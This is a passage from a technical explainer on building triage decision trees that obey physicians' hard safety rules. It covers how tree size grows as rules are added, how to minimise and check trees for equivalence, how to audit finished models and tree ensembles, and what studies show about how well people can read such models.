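Each rule added at the root multiplies the tree by $k$, so the tree grows exponentially with the number of rules. Adding four rules like Rule 1, on eight different inputs, grows the triage tree from 7 nodes to 17, 37, 77 and then 157. A layer with the same four rules has 19 nodes. With ten rules, the tree has 10,237 nodes and the layer has 37.

A cleverer arrangement cannot always avoid this. Take $n$ rules that all require intensive care. Each has $k$ yes/no tests on inputs that no other rule uses, and patients who meet no rule go home. Now consider the patients who fail every rule on exactly one test. There are $k$ ways to fail each rule, so there are $k^n$ such patients, and all of them go home. No two can share a leaf, for the following reason:

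1. Suppose two of them, $x$ and $y$, reach the same leaf. For some rule they fail different tests, so $x$ fails a test $t$ that $y$ passes.
2. The path to the leaf cannot include $t$, because $x$ and $y$ would have parted there.
3. Change $x$'s answer to $t$ from no to yes and leave everything else alone. This new patient follows the same path to the same leaf, and so goes home.
4. But $t$ was the only test of that rule that $x$ failed. The new patient meets the whole rule and must go to intensive care, which is a contradiction.

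For $n$ rules with $k$ tests each, any single tree therefore needs at least $k^n$ leaves that send patients home, however it was learned or edited. A rule list needs only $nk$ tests. For ten rules with two tests each, the tree needs at least 1,024 such leaves, while the list needs 20 tests. This holds even if the rules have different conclusions, as long as none of them sends patients home.

Converting trees to rules makes the model grow much less than converting rules to trees. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that rules can represent a tree of depth $L$ with at most $2^{L-1}$ rules of length $L$, but the reverse does not hold. For a yes/no decision, the list only needs rules for the leaves that give "yes", and two neighbouring "yes" leaves can merge into one shorter rule.

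Durdymyradov and Moshkov (2024), in *Greedy Algorithm for Inference of Decision Trees from Decision Rule Systems*, study the related task of finding all the rules that apply to a case. They report that the smallest tree for this task can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the rule set. To avoid building the tree, they work out only the path for the case at hand. In each round, the program takes the longest rules that might still apply and picks a small set of inputs with at least one from each rule. After reading those inputs' values, it drops the rules they contradict and shortens the others.

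This could save a nurse some measurements, because a rule set that mentions many inputs may need only a few for any one patient. But the guarantee is loose. If the best possible tree never needs more than $h$ inputs, and the rules mention at most $v$ values of any input, the program needs at most $h^3\ln(v+1)+h$ inputs, or about 92 when $h=5$ and $v=1$.

### When real rules avoid the explosion

The proof needs rules with at least two tests each and no inputs in common. Medical rules often fail one of these conditions:

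- If every rule has one test, then $k=1$ and $k^n=1$. Ten rules like Rule 2 form a simple chain with a single "home" leaf.
- If the rules share a test, the tree can ask it first. Suppose all ten two-test rules begin with "saturation below 90". Patients with normal oxygen go home at once, and the others go through the ten remaining tests in a chain. The tree then needs two "home" leaves instead of 1,024, and has 23 nodes in all.
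- If no patient can meet two of the premises, the tree can sort patients first. With one rule for each of ten age bands, it takes nine tests to find the band and one more test in each, for 39 nodes.

The proof also assumes that every combination of answers is possible, so facts that link the inputs can reduce the number of leaves. In experiments by Audemard and colleagues, inserting up to 100 rules left some trees almost unchanged and made others hundreds of times larger.

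A hospital can estimate how large the model will get before building it by listing the inputs in each rule. A single tree may stay small if the rules mostly concern oxygen and breathing, but if they cover ten unrelated dangers with two or three conditions each, only a rule layer will be readable.

### What a rule does to accuracy

All three placements give every patient the same decision, and only patients who meet the premise can get a new one. Let $p$ be the share of cases that the rule covers, $a$ the old model's accuracy on those cases, and $r$ the share of them in which the rule agrees with the recorded outcome. The loss of accuracy is

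$$p\,(a-r).$$

Suppose a rule covers 2% of cases, the old model is right on $a=90\%$ of them, and the rule agrees with the records on $r=60\%$. Adding the rule lowers accuracy by $0.02\times(0.90-0.60)=0.006$, or 0.6 percentage points. In 10,000 records, the rule covers 200. The old model gets 180 of these right and the rule gets 120, so there are 60 more errors. If $r$ is higher than $a$, accuracy rises.

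The hospital can add up the losses from several ranked rules, counting each record only under the rule that decides it. The formula does not apply to a retrained tree, whose decisions may also change for records outside the rule's premise.

$r$ is hard to measure for narrow rules because few records meet their premises. An agreement of 60% on 200 records has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. On the 20 records that meet the premise of Rule 1, the same agreement has a margin of about 21 points.

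The more serious problem is that $r$ measures agreement with the records, which may be wrong about exactly these patients. Suppose the recorded outcome is what past staff decided. In the example, they sent 80 of the 200 patients somewhere other than intensive care, and each of those counts as an error for the rule. Now suppose a panel of physicians reviews the 80 and finds that 70 should have gone to intensive care. The rule is then right on 190 of the 200, while the old model is right on at most 150 because it copied at least 50 of the 70 mistakes, so the apparent loss of 0.6 points is actually a gain of at least 0.4 points.

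A sound rule can look even worse if the records show who died. In the pneumonia data, asthma looked protective because intensive care had saved the patients who had it. When a rule contradicts the records, it therefore seems better to review a sample of the disputed cases than to reject the rule because of the measured loss.

### Making the tree smaller without changing a decision

A reduction that doesn't change the decision for any possible patient cannot break a rule the model already obeyed. The two simplest such reductions, both used on edited trees, are removing tests whose answers an earlier test already determines and merging leaves when both answers to a test lead to the same decision.

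Neither shrinks the 31-node triage tree, because every test in it still separates some patients. Rearranging the tests helps more, since the tree with both rules at the root makes the same decisions with 19 nodes. The argument about shared leaves shows that no single tree can do better. "Home" needs two leaves, one for patients whose saturation excludes them from Rule 1 and one for those whose breathing does. "Ward" needs five: two for feverish patients with slower hearts, two for younger patients with racing hearts, and one for hospice orders. "Intensive care" needs three, because the group that meets Rule 1 overlaps with the group of older patients with racing hearts, and leaves cannot overlap. That makes ten leaves in total, and a binary tree with ten leaves has 19 nodes.

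For larger trees, finding the smallest equivalent tree is hard. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) credits Zantema and Bodlaender with the first proof that the problem is NP-hard, and Sieling with a proof that even approximating the smallest size is NP-hard. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that approximation is NP-hard for any constant factor. So no known fast method guarantees a tree at most, say, a hundred times the smallest size.

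Checking a proposed reduction is much easier. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that a program can decide in polynomial time whether two trees always give the same decision. One way is to compare each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other, looking for pairs whose regions overlap but whose decisions differ. The 31-node and 19-node trees have 16 and 10 leaves, so this takes $16\times10=160$ comparisons. The hospital can shrink a tree by any method and check the result afterwards.

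A minimum-size solver can do the rearranging for small trees. *Witty* (Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds the smallest tree that classifies every training example correctly. It starts with a single leaf, picks an example that the tree gets wrong, and tries every way of correcting it by adding one test and one leaf. Each leaf keeps one example as a "witness" that later changes may not move to another leaf, which removes many possibilities from the search. The program also calculates a lower bound on how many more tests a partial tree needs, and abandons the tree if the total would be too large.

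Witty solved 388 of 700 test problems, compared with 371 for MurTree, the best earlier program. It was on average 32 times faster, though the median was only seven times. (The comparison leaves out problems that both programs solved in under a second.)

The solver guarantees correct answers only on its examples, so a tree trained on the hospital's 10,000 records could easily stop following Rule 1. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the examples itself. The triage tree and its two rules use six yes/no tests, which divide all possible patients into $2^6=64$ groups. One invented patient from each group, labelled with the current model's decision, covers every case. The smallest tree for those 64 patients is therefore the smallest tree that makes the same decisions as the current model for every patient. Witty handles only two decisions so far, so triage would need an extended version. The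 number of groups also doubles with each further test on a new input, and exceeds a million at 20 tests.

### Sharing parts and merging rules

The lower bound of 19 nodes holds only for trees. A decision diagram can be smaller because identical branches can share a single copy. Merging the two copies of the triage tree below Rule 1 reduces the model to 12 nodes, the same number as with a rule layer. Merging all leaves with the same decision as well reduces it to nine nodes, of which six are tests and three are leaves. These merges don't change any patient's decision.

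In *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification*, Florio, Martins and colleagues (2022) train decision diagrams directly from data with an integer program. They point out that a diagram's width does not have to grow exponentially with its depth, as a tree's can. With at most 15 tests per diagram and ten minutes per run, the solver proved the result optimal in 32% of runs across 54 datasets. Optimal diagrams and trees with ordinary one-input tests had similar accuracy on the 18 datasets where they could be compared.

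Diagrams are harder to follow in one respect, because several paths can lead to the same test and a reader who starts in the middle cannot tell which answers came before. The inputs that reach a leaf also no longer form a single box, so a program has to check each path or use a solver.

Long rule layers can also be shortened. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns rules that describe normal network traffic, each one a box of allowed ranges, and then merges them without changing the total region they accept. It turns each threshold into a yes/no variable, such as "at least 90", and uses a standard method for simplifying electronic circuits to look for fewer boxes that cover the same region. The method can ignore impossible combinations, such as a value that is at least 95 but not at least 90. Finding the fewest boxes is NP-hard with three or more inputs, so the program produces a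 good solution that is not necessarily the smallest.

A hospital might merge a rule for 31 to 40 breaths a minute with one for more than 40 if both require low oxygen and give the same decision. Because the rules in its layer are ranked, the merge is safe only if no rule ranked between the two applies to the same patients and gives a different decision.

### Shortening the explanation of one decision

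To find out why a patient went to intensive care, a reader follows only one path through the tree, but some tests on that path may not have affected the decision. Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 100, a temperature of 37.5, a saturation of 86 and 34 breaths a minute. In the 19-node tree with leaves edited for Rule 1, this patient's path has four conditions. The conditions on heart rate and temperature are irrelevant, because Rule 1 sends the patient to intensive care regardless of them.

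*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a test for whether a condition can be removed from a path. It can be removed if every path with a different decision still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions. The test requires no data, and its running time grows with the square of the tree's size. For the 19-node tree, it removes 9 of the 35 conditions on the ten paths. The three paths that the edit created for Rule 1 all shrink to "saturation below 90 and breathing rate above 30", which is the rule as the physicians wrote it.

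*Relevance-Aware Rule* (Hong, Lee et al., 2026) describes a shortcut for removing conditions from paths. If one answer to a test leads straight to a "home" leaf, the paths to any "home" leaves below the other answer can drop that test. A patient who meets the remaining conditions either follows the original path or leaves it at a dropped test, and reaches "home" either way. A path can drop several such tests at once, because the first one where the patient leaves the path leads straight to "home". In the 19-node triage tree, the shortcut removes only four conditions and leaves two of the three paths for Rule 1 at full length.

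They compared four methods on trees of depth 6 or less, using eight datasets and 30 random splits of each. The trees came from a greedy learner and an optimising one. In the table, the first figure is for optimised trees and the second for greedy ones.

| Method | Conditions removed | Test cases where rules disagree | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8.4% / 8.6% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
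| Full path test | 8.3% / 10.8% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Looser method of Hong and colleagues | 27.2% / 27.3% | 2.8% / 2.3% | +0.5 / +0.6 |
| Quinlan's method from 1987 | 62.2% / 63.6% | 50.6% / 55.4% | +0.8 / +1.0 |

The shortcut and the full path test preserve every decision. The shortcut was about 23 times faster on trees with 128 leaves, but both took well under a second. Neither makes the tree itself smaller, because each leaf still has its own rule.

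The looser method uses the training records. Each test raises the share of a given outcome on one side and lowers it on the other. The method looks for conditions on the path to a "home" leaf that lowered the share of "home", and deletes them if the rule's success rate on the training records stays within a chosen tolerance. The researchers chose the tolerance for each dataset to keep average accuracy from falling and disagreements below 5%, which partly explains why the changes in the table are small.

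This would be risky for a safety rule. If good care has made patients with low oxygen do well in the records, the condition "saturation at least 90" will seem to lower the share of patients who are safe to send home. The method would then treat the condition as suspect, and the few severe cases would hardly affect the success rate. If the condition were deleted, the rule could send patients with low oxygen home.

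McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, simplify all the paths together. They write down every path to a decision and repeatedly merge paths that differ in a single answer, so that "A and B" and "A and not B" become just "A". The result is a minimal list of alternatives that reproduces the tree's decision on every complete input. In the 31-node triage tree, four paths with 18 conditions lead to intensive care. The minimal version has two alternatives with six conditions:

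- no hospice order, saturation below 90 and breathing rate above 30
- no hospice order, heart rate above 110 and age over 60

The minimal form can also handle some missing values, because it gives a decision whenever the known values determine it. A tree that tests the breathing rate first cannot reach a decision if nobody has measured that rate, even when a saturation of 97 already excludes Rule 1.

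The researchers also used their method to count how many nearly optimal trees are distinct. For predicting reoffending, they found 12,785 trees on average. Removing those with trivially redundant tests left 3,913, and counting each group of equivalent trees once left 2,135. Across four datasets, only 8% to 20% of the trees were distinct. A hospital choosing from such a list has to check its rules only once per group of equivalent trees.

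*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* argues that the merging step can take exponential time and memory on some trees, and can give wrong answers about equivalence unless two conditions hold. It offers polynomial-time methods for the same tasks. The merging step should still cause no trouble for a tree as small as the triage example.

### Reductions that change some decisions

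Ordinary pruning makes a tree smaller but changes some of its decisions. Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited*, study its two basic operations. Subtree replacement swaps a test and everything below it for a single leaf, labelled with the most common outcome among its training records. Subtree raising removes a test and one of its branches, and moves the other branch up. Either can remove a test that a safety rule needs, so the hospital should finish ordinary pruning before it inserts any rules. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) notes that Quinlan warned in 1987 that pruning can remove rare special cases.

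The best set of replacements takes only polynomial time to find, whereas the best set of raisings is NP-complete. For replacement, the program works up from the leaves. Let $E(v,q)$ be the smallest number of errors below node $v$ after removing exactly $q$ tests there. If $u$ and $w$ are the two nodes directly below $v$, and some tests remain, then

$$E(v,q)=\min_{0\le j\le q}\big[E(u,j)+E(w,q-j)\big].$$

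If no tests remain, $v$ has become a leaf, and $E(v,q)$ is the number of errors that leaf makes.

A small change would make this safe for hard rules. When $v$ becomes a leaf, the program should consider only decisions that the rules allow for every patient who can reach that leaf, and set the error to infinity if no such decision exists. It would then find the most accurate tree of each size that replacement can produce without breaking a rule.

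In the 19-node triage tree, for example, one copy of the old tree handles patients with low saturation who are breathing calmly and have no hospice order. The rules allow any decision for them. If most of those patients went to the ward in the past, a single "ward" leaf could replace that copy's seven nodes, shrinking the tree to 13 nodes. Some patients would get a different decision, but Rules 1 and 2 would still hold for everyone.

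Merging branches to shrink a decision diagram carries a similar risk. *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification* (2022) describes merging "compatible" branches as well as identical ones. A branch that no training record reaches has the label "unknown", and merging it assumes that it behaves like the branch it joins. In a model learned from the hospital's records, the branch for severe breathlessness could well be unknown, so the hospital should fill in the decisions its rules require before merging any branches.

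## Checking and auditing the finished model

Every edit, reduction or conversion can remove a rule from the model without anybody noticing. The hospital should therefore audit the exact version that staff will use. Suppose the physicians have stopped changing their rules, and the hospital wants to adopt the 19-node tree with both rules at the top:

```
hospice order on file?
├─ yes: ward
└─ no:  saturation below 90?
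        ├─ yes: breathing rate above 30?
        │       ├─ yes: intensive care
        │       └─ no:  triage tree
        └─ no:  triage tree
```

The audit has four steps:

1. Prove each rule on the final tree by comparing its premise with every leaf region. Rule 2 outranks Rule 1, so the check for Rule 1 covers only patients without a hospice order.
2. Find one possible patient for every leaf. If a leaf has none, nobody can ever reach it, and the hospital should remove it.
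3. Run the software on invented patients at each threshold and just to either side of it.
4. Run the software on missing and impossible values.

With two rules and ten leaves, the proof takes 20 comparisons. It covers every possible patient, but it applies only to the tree as written. A program that rounds its inputs or reads the wrong column can still break a rule that the tree satisfies, so steps 3 and 4 use the running software.

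### A failed check

Suppose a programmer copies the tree into new software and writes "saturation at most 89" instead of "below 90". The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers. If all 10,000 past records give saturation in whole numbers, the copy makes the same decision as the original on every one, so an accuracy test on those records would not reveal the difference.

The proof does find the mistake. Here is the comparison between Rule 1 and one of the tree's two "home" leaves:

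| Input | Range at the leaf | Range in Rule 1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice order | no | no | no |
| Saturation | above 89 | below 90 | between 89 and 90 |
| Breathing rate | any | above 30 | above 30 |
| Heart rate | at most 110 | any | at most 110 |
| Temperature | at most 38.5 | any | at most 38.5 |
| Age | any | any | any |

The ranges overlap on every input and the leaf's decision is "home", so it is a violating leaf. One patient in the overlap is a 50-year-old with a saturation of 89.5, 34 breaths a minute, a heart rate of 100 and a temperature of 37.5. Two "ward" leaves fail the same way. Such patients will appear in the data as soon as the hospital buys sensors that report decimals or the software starts averaging several readings.

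The check would have passed if the auditor had added the background fact that saturation is always a whole number. That was true of the old sensors, but assuming it would have hidden the mistake until somebody replaced them. The audit should rely on as few such facts as possible and list the ones it uses.

### Thresholds, blanks and impossible values

To test Rule 1 at its thresholds, the hospital can invent eight patients who all have a heart rate of 100, a temperature of 37.5 and an age of 50. A 72-year-old with a racing heart wouldn't test the rule, because that patient would go to intensive care even if Rule 1 were missing.

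| Saturation | Breathing rate | No hospice order | Hospice order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.9 | 31 | intensive care | ward |
| 89.9 | 30 | home | ward |
| 90 | 31 | home | ward |
| 90 | 30 | home | ward |

The faulty copy sends the first patient home. A physician who reads the table may also object to the third row, where the software correctly follows the rule and sends home someone with a saturation of 90 and 31 breaths a minute. That objection would be a reason to change the rule.

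Missing values need their own tests because a blank does not belong to any leaf region. Many programs store a missing number as a special value, and any "less than" or "greater than" comparison with it comes out false. A breathless patient without an oxygen reading therefore gets a "no" on the test "saturation below 90?" and can be sent home. If the test were written as "saturation at least 90?", the answer would also be "no", but the patient would go down the low-oxygen branch. The auditor checks that the software follows the physicians' earlier decisions to wait for both measurements and to treat a missing hospice order as no order.

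Impossible values still fall into a leaf region because the regions have no outer limits, so the tree would treat a saturation of 860 like one of 97. The auditor should enter values such as 860, 0.86, 0 and −5, and confirm that the software rejects each one and prompts for a new measurement.

All four steps have to run again after every pruning, retraining or conversion. Pruning can delete a rule's tests, retraining can change any leaf, and conversion can shift a threshold slightly. For example, a threshold of 0.9 becomes about 0.89999998 when converted from 64-bit to 32-bit storage. If the measurements stay in 64 bits, a patient at exactly 0.9 no longer passes the test "at most 0.9".

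A rule layer needs the same tests. Testing Dai and colleagues' cancer system on a few invented patients might well have exposed its wrongly coded exception.

### Why an ensemble is harder to check

In a single tree, each leaf gives a decision, so we can check the leaves one at a time. An ensemble combines many trees, and each leaf contributes only a vote or a number, so the decision depends on which leaves a patient reaches across all the trees.

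Take three tiny trees that each add a number to a score. Patients go to intensive care if the total is at least 0.

| Tree | Test | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | saturation below 90? | +2 | −2 |
| B | heart rate at most 110? | −1.5 | +1 |
| C | heart rate at most 120? | +0.5 | −1 |

Every patient who meets the premise of Rule 1 gets +2 from tree A. The lowest values in B and C, −1.5 and −1, would together bring the total to −0.5 and break the rule, but no patient can get both, because −1.5 requires a heart rate of at most 110 and −1 requires one above 120. The lowest possible total for these patients is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the ensemble obeys Rule 1.

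A model with 100 trees of eight leaves each has $8^{100}$ combinations of leaves, about $2\times10^{90}$. Many are impossible, but the rest can still be far too many to list. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph with showing that such checks are NP-complete.

Their own program, Veritas, avoids listing every combination. It looks for the highest score an ensemble can give, and reversing the signs makes it look for the lowest, which is what Rule 1 needs:

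1. It removes every leaf that no patient covered by the rule can reach.
2. It picks one leaf from the first tree, then one from the second, and so on, dropping any choice that no patient could match.
3. For each partial choice, it adds the values picked so far to the lowest value still possible in each remaining tree. The true total cannot be lower than this estimate.
4. It always continues with the partial choice that has the lowest estimate.

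In the example, the estimate after tree A is −0.5. Picking the −1.5 leaf in tree B rules out the −1 leaf in tree C, so the estimate rises to 1. Picking the other leaf in tree B gives an estimate of 2. Every remaining estimate is at least 0, which proves the rule.

Veritas can therefore give a useful answer before it finishes. If it finds a complete combination with a total below 0, it can construct an example of a patient who breaks the rule. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the hospital does not know whether the ensemble obeys the rule and should not assume that it does.

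An earlier method by Chen and colleagues merges the trees in rounds. An ensemble of 100 trees needs at most seven rounds, but each is exponentially harder than the last, so the method often stalls after a few. It produces a concrete example only if it finishes all the rounds. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas found exact answers more often and was orders of magnitude faster. Veritas can also compare two patients who differ in one input, which would let a hospital check whether lower oxygen ever reduces the level of care.

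Size rarely makes a single tree hard to check. An and colleagues' larger heating tree had 1,646 leaves, so checking it against 20 rules would take 32,920 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. No single size limit applies to ensembles, because the difficulty depends on how many leaves overlap as well as the number of trees. Vidal and Ferry note more generally that an NP-hard problem can still be manageable in practice.

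Some forests are easy to check because of how they were built. In the triage forest edited with one condition per tree, 51 of the 101 trees, a majority, each obey Rule 1, so the auditor can prove that the forest obeys it by checking those trees one at a time. But a forest can also obey a rule when fewer than half of its trees obey it on their own, because different trees can form the majority for different patients.

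### How well people can read a tree

A computer can prove that the model follows the hospital's written rules, but people still have to notice dangers that no rule covers. Researchers found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data by reading their models, since nobody had yet written a rule about asthma.

The most detailed study of how people read trees is *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016). They asked 69 people questions about trees that classify animals, each with 3 to 11 leaves. The 52 people who finished the survey were 26 computing students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists.

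| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the tree's decision for one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which properties would have to change for a different decision | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The depth of the leaf people needed for their answer mattered most. When they had to find a decision, a deeper leaf made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, but they made no more mistakes. The number of leaves mattered more when people judged the whole tree. Across 11 trees, how hard people found a tree had a correlation of 0.97 with its number of leaves and 0.57 with its depth.

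When people in this study compared two nine-leaf trees, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, they had almost no preference on average. Nanfack and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as showing that depth directly affects how well people understand a tree.

These results apply quite well to the triage tree. Adding both rules at the top increased its size from 4 leaves to 10, and over 90% of the people in the study found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. But a nurse checking where one patient should go still follows a single path. For a patient with normal oxygen and no hospice order, that path now has four tests instead of two, which should make it slower to follow but still easy. The version with edited leaves has 16 leaves, more than any tree in the study.

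Checking a rule by eye is most like checking whether the tree agrees with a statement, a task people got right 96% of the time. At that rate, and if the checks were independent, someone checking 20 rules would get them all right only 44% of the time. Checking by eye should therefore not replace the computer's proof, even for a small tree.

The experts also did better than the students, finding the unusual property 89% of the time compared with 64%. Nobody in the study was a nurse working a busy shift, so the times and error rates are probably a poor guide to those in a real emergency department.

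The study also has practical advice for wall charts. People found a tree printed as plain text much harder to understand than a drawn one, and meaningful names helped. Statements containing "not" caused more trouble than extra depth or leaves, so "saturation below 90" is better than "saturation not at least 90".

### Tables, rules and other formats

A decision table may be easier to read than a tree. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and two kinds of rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011). Business students with no experience of the formats had to classify cases, check statements and decide whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most said tables were the easiest to use. A hospital could print its finished tree as a table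 with one row per leaf, but it should then check the table against the safety rules too.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. They recruited people online and asked them to work out a model's recommendation, verify a given one, or say whether changing one input would affect it. The models recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 10, the number of times relevant conditions appeared from 2 to 5, and the number of intermediate concepts from 1 to 5. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the model uses as a unit, sometimes under its own name.

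Adding intermediate concepts affected people's performance most, followed by adding length and then repeating conditions. The order was the same for all three tasks and for both food and medicine. If it also holds for trees, replacing Rule 1's two conditions with the label "respiratory distress" might make the chart shorter but harder to use. The many repeated oxygen and breathing tests in a tree with edited leaves may be less of a problem than they seem, although they also make the tree longer.

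Smaller studies also suggest that comparing many rules takes extra effort. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of 20 rules. They completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and made few mistakes, but a task that required searching and comparing several rules took them extra time. One of them had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students learned to use models from five methods and applied each to two cases. The model from the most concise method took them less than half as long to apply as the models from two of the others, and their accuracy with it was among the highest.

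In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers trained people to use trees to spot suspected cancer, then built a model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree. Choosing trees with this model improved people's understanding and decisions in a second set of experiments, on Crohn's disease. A hospital with several trees that obey the same rules could use such a model to choose between them, or test them with its own nurses.

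### Whether smaller is always clearer

Most of these experiments favour smaller models, but researchers disagree about how general that result is, and even about what earlier studies found. Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson as showing that complexity makes models harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be easier to interpret.

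Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people online. They showed people pairs of rules, usually a short one and a longer one, and asked which was more plausible. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they preferred longer ones.

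This is consistent with the finding that people use short models faster. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between a comprehensible model, which people can apply without mistakes, and a plausible one, which they are willing to accept. A tree that sends everyone to intensive care is comprehensible, but no physician would accept it. Experts may also find a tree of depth two too simple for medicine, and Nanfack and colleagues warn that experts will reject a whole tree if its rules do not match what they know.

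A plausible-sounding rule can also mislead an auditor. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed statement more likely than a simpler one that includes it. For example, adding "and the patient is confused" to Rule 1 would make it sound more like a description of a dangerously ill patient, but the rule would no longer protect breathless patients who are thinking clearly. Kliegr (2017) argues in a doctoral thesis that making rule-based models more concise can reduce many such biases.

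The number of leaves also doesn't measure how hard each test is to read. *Literati* (2026) describes a method for learning trees with tests more complicated than a single threshold. On a dataset about rice, one of these trees with 20 leaves was as accurate on the training data as an ordinary tree with 40. The comparison did not involve readers, so it does not show whether the smaller tree is easier to follow.

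It seems best to judge a model's size by what people need to do with it. A nurse needs short paths for common patients, and a physician who approves the whole tree needs few leaves. Neither of these needs is a good reason to remove a test that a safety rule requires.

### When a model obeys its rules but is still unsafe

A model can pass the whole audit and still harm patients, because the audit doesn't check whether the rules themselves are adequate. Rule 1 doesn't cover the patient with a saturation of 70 and only 8 breaths a minute, so the 19-node tree, which passes every check, can send that patient home.

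Rule 2 has a different fault. It sends every patient with a hospice order to the ward, including someone who came in with a small cut and wants to spend their remaining time at home. The physicians had in mind patients who would otherwise go to intensive care, but the rule also covers people who should go home. They could change its conclusion to "home or the ward", but would then have to check for conflicts again.

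Other rules become wrong over time. The rule that kept patients with suspected measles out of the ward made sense because the ward had no isolation rooms. If the hospital builds some, the rule will send patients to intensive care unnecessarily.

To find such problems, the hospital should look at what happened to patients, such as those who went home and came back within two days needing intensive care. Each case points to a different repair:

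| What the review finds | What to fix |
|---|---|
| A rule applied and the software broke it | the model or the software |
| A rule applied, the software obeyed it, and the decision was harmful | the rule's conclusion, or a missing exception |
| A rule should have applied, but a measurement was wrong | the sensor or the way staff use it |
| No rule applied | the tree, or a gap in the rules |

Reviewing outcomes is less useful for deciding whether to withdraw a rule. If Rule 1 works, more breathless patients will survive, and somebody may later conclude from the records that the rule is unnecessary. This would repeat the mistake about asthma. The physicians should withdraw Rule 1 only if they have a medical reason to think these patients would also do well elsewhere.

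### What to record about each rule

Those physicians may not be the ones who wrote the rule, so the hospital needs a record of each one. An invented record for Rule 1 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | saturation below 90% and more than 30 breaths a minute: intensive care |
| Rank and exceptions | below Rule 2, so it does not apply to patients with a hospice order |
| Author | the physician who wrote it, and the two who approved it |
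| Reason | these patients can get worse within minutes, and the original tree never tested oxygen |
| Dates | written in March 2026, next review in March 2027 or when the sensors change |
| Cases changed | 14 of 10,000 past records, with the old and new decision for each |
| Last check | date, version of the model, background facts used, and result |

To fill in the cases changed, the hospital runs the model with and without the rule on its past records and lists every difference. Only 20 records meet the premise of Rule 1, so a list of 14 is short enough for a physician to read in full. The list is also a check on the edit. If it includes a patient with a saturation of 97, something other than the rule has changed. (After retraining, such differences are normal, and the physicians have to review them separately.)

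Rules and software can stop matching as they change. A hospital can avoid this by keeping the rules, the model's version and the result of the last check together. Keeping the case that prompted each rule, as ripple-down rules do, also helps, because a real patient often shows what the rule's author was worried about better than a threshold does.

The reason is probably the most important entry. If the measles rule is recorded only as "home or intensive care", nobody can tell whether it is safe to remove. If the record also includes the reason, that the ward has no isolation rooms, whoever plans new rooms will know that the rule needs review. The hospital should also keep the records of withdrawn rules, with the reasons for withdrawal, so that nobody restores an old rule without knowing what was wrong with it.
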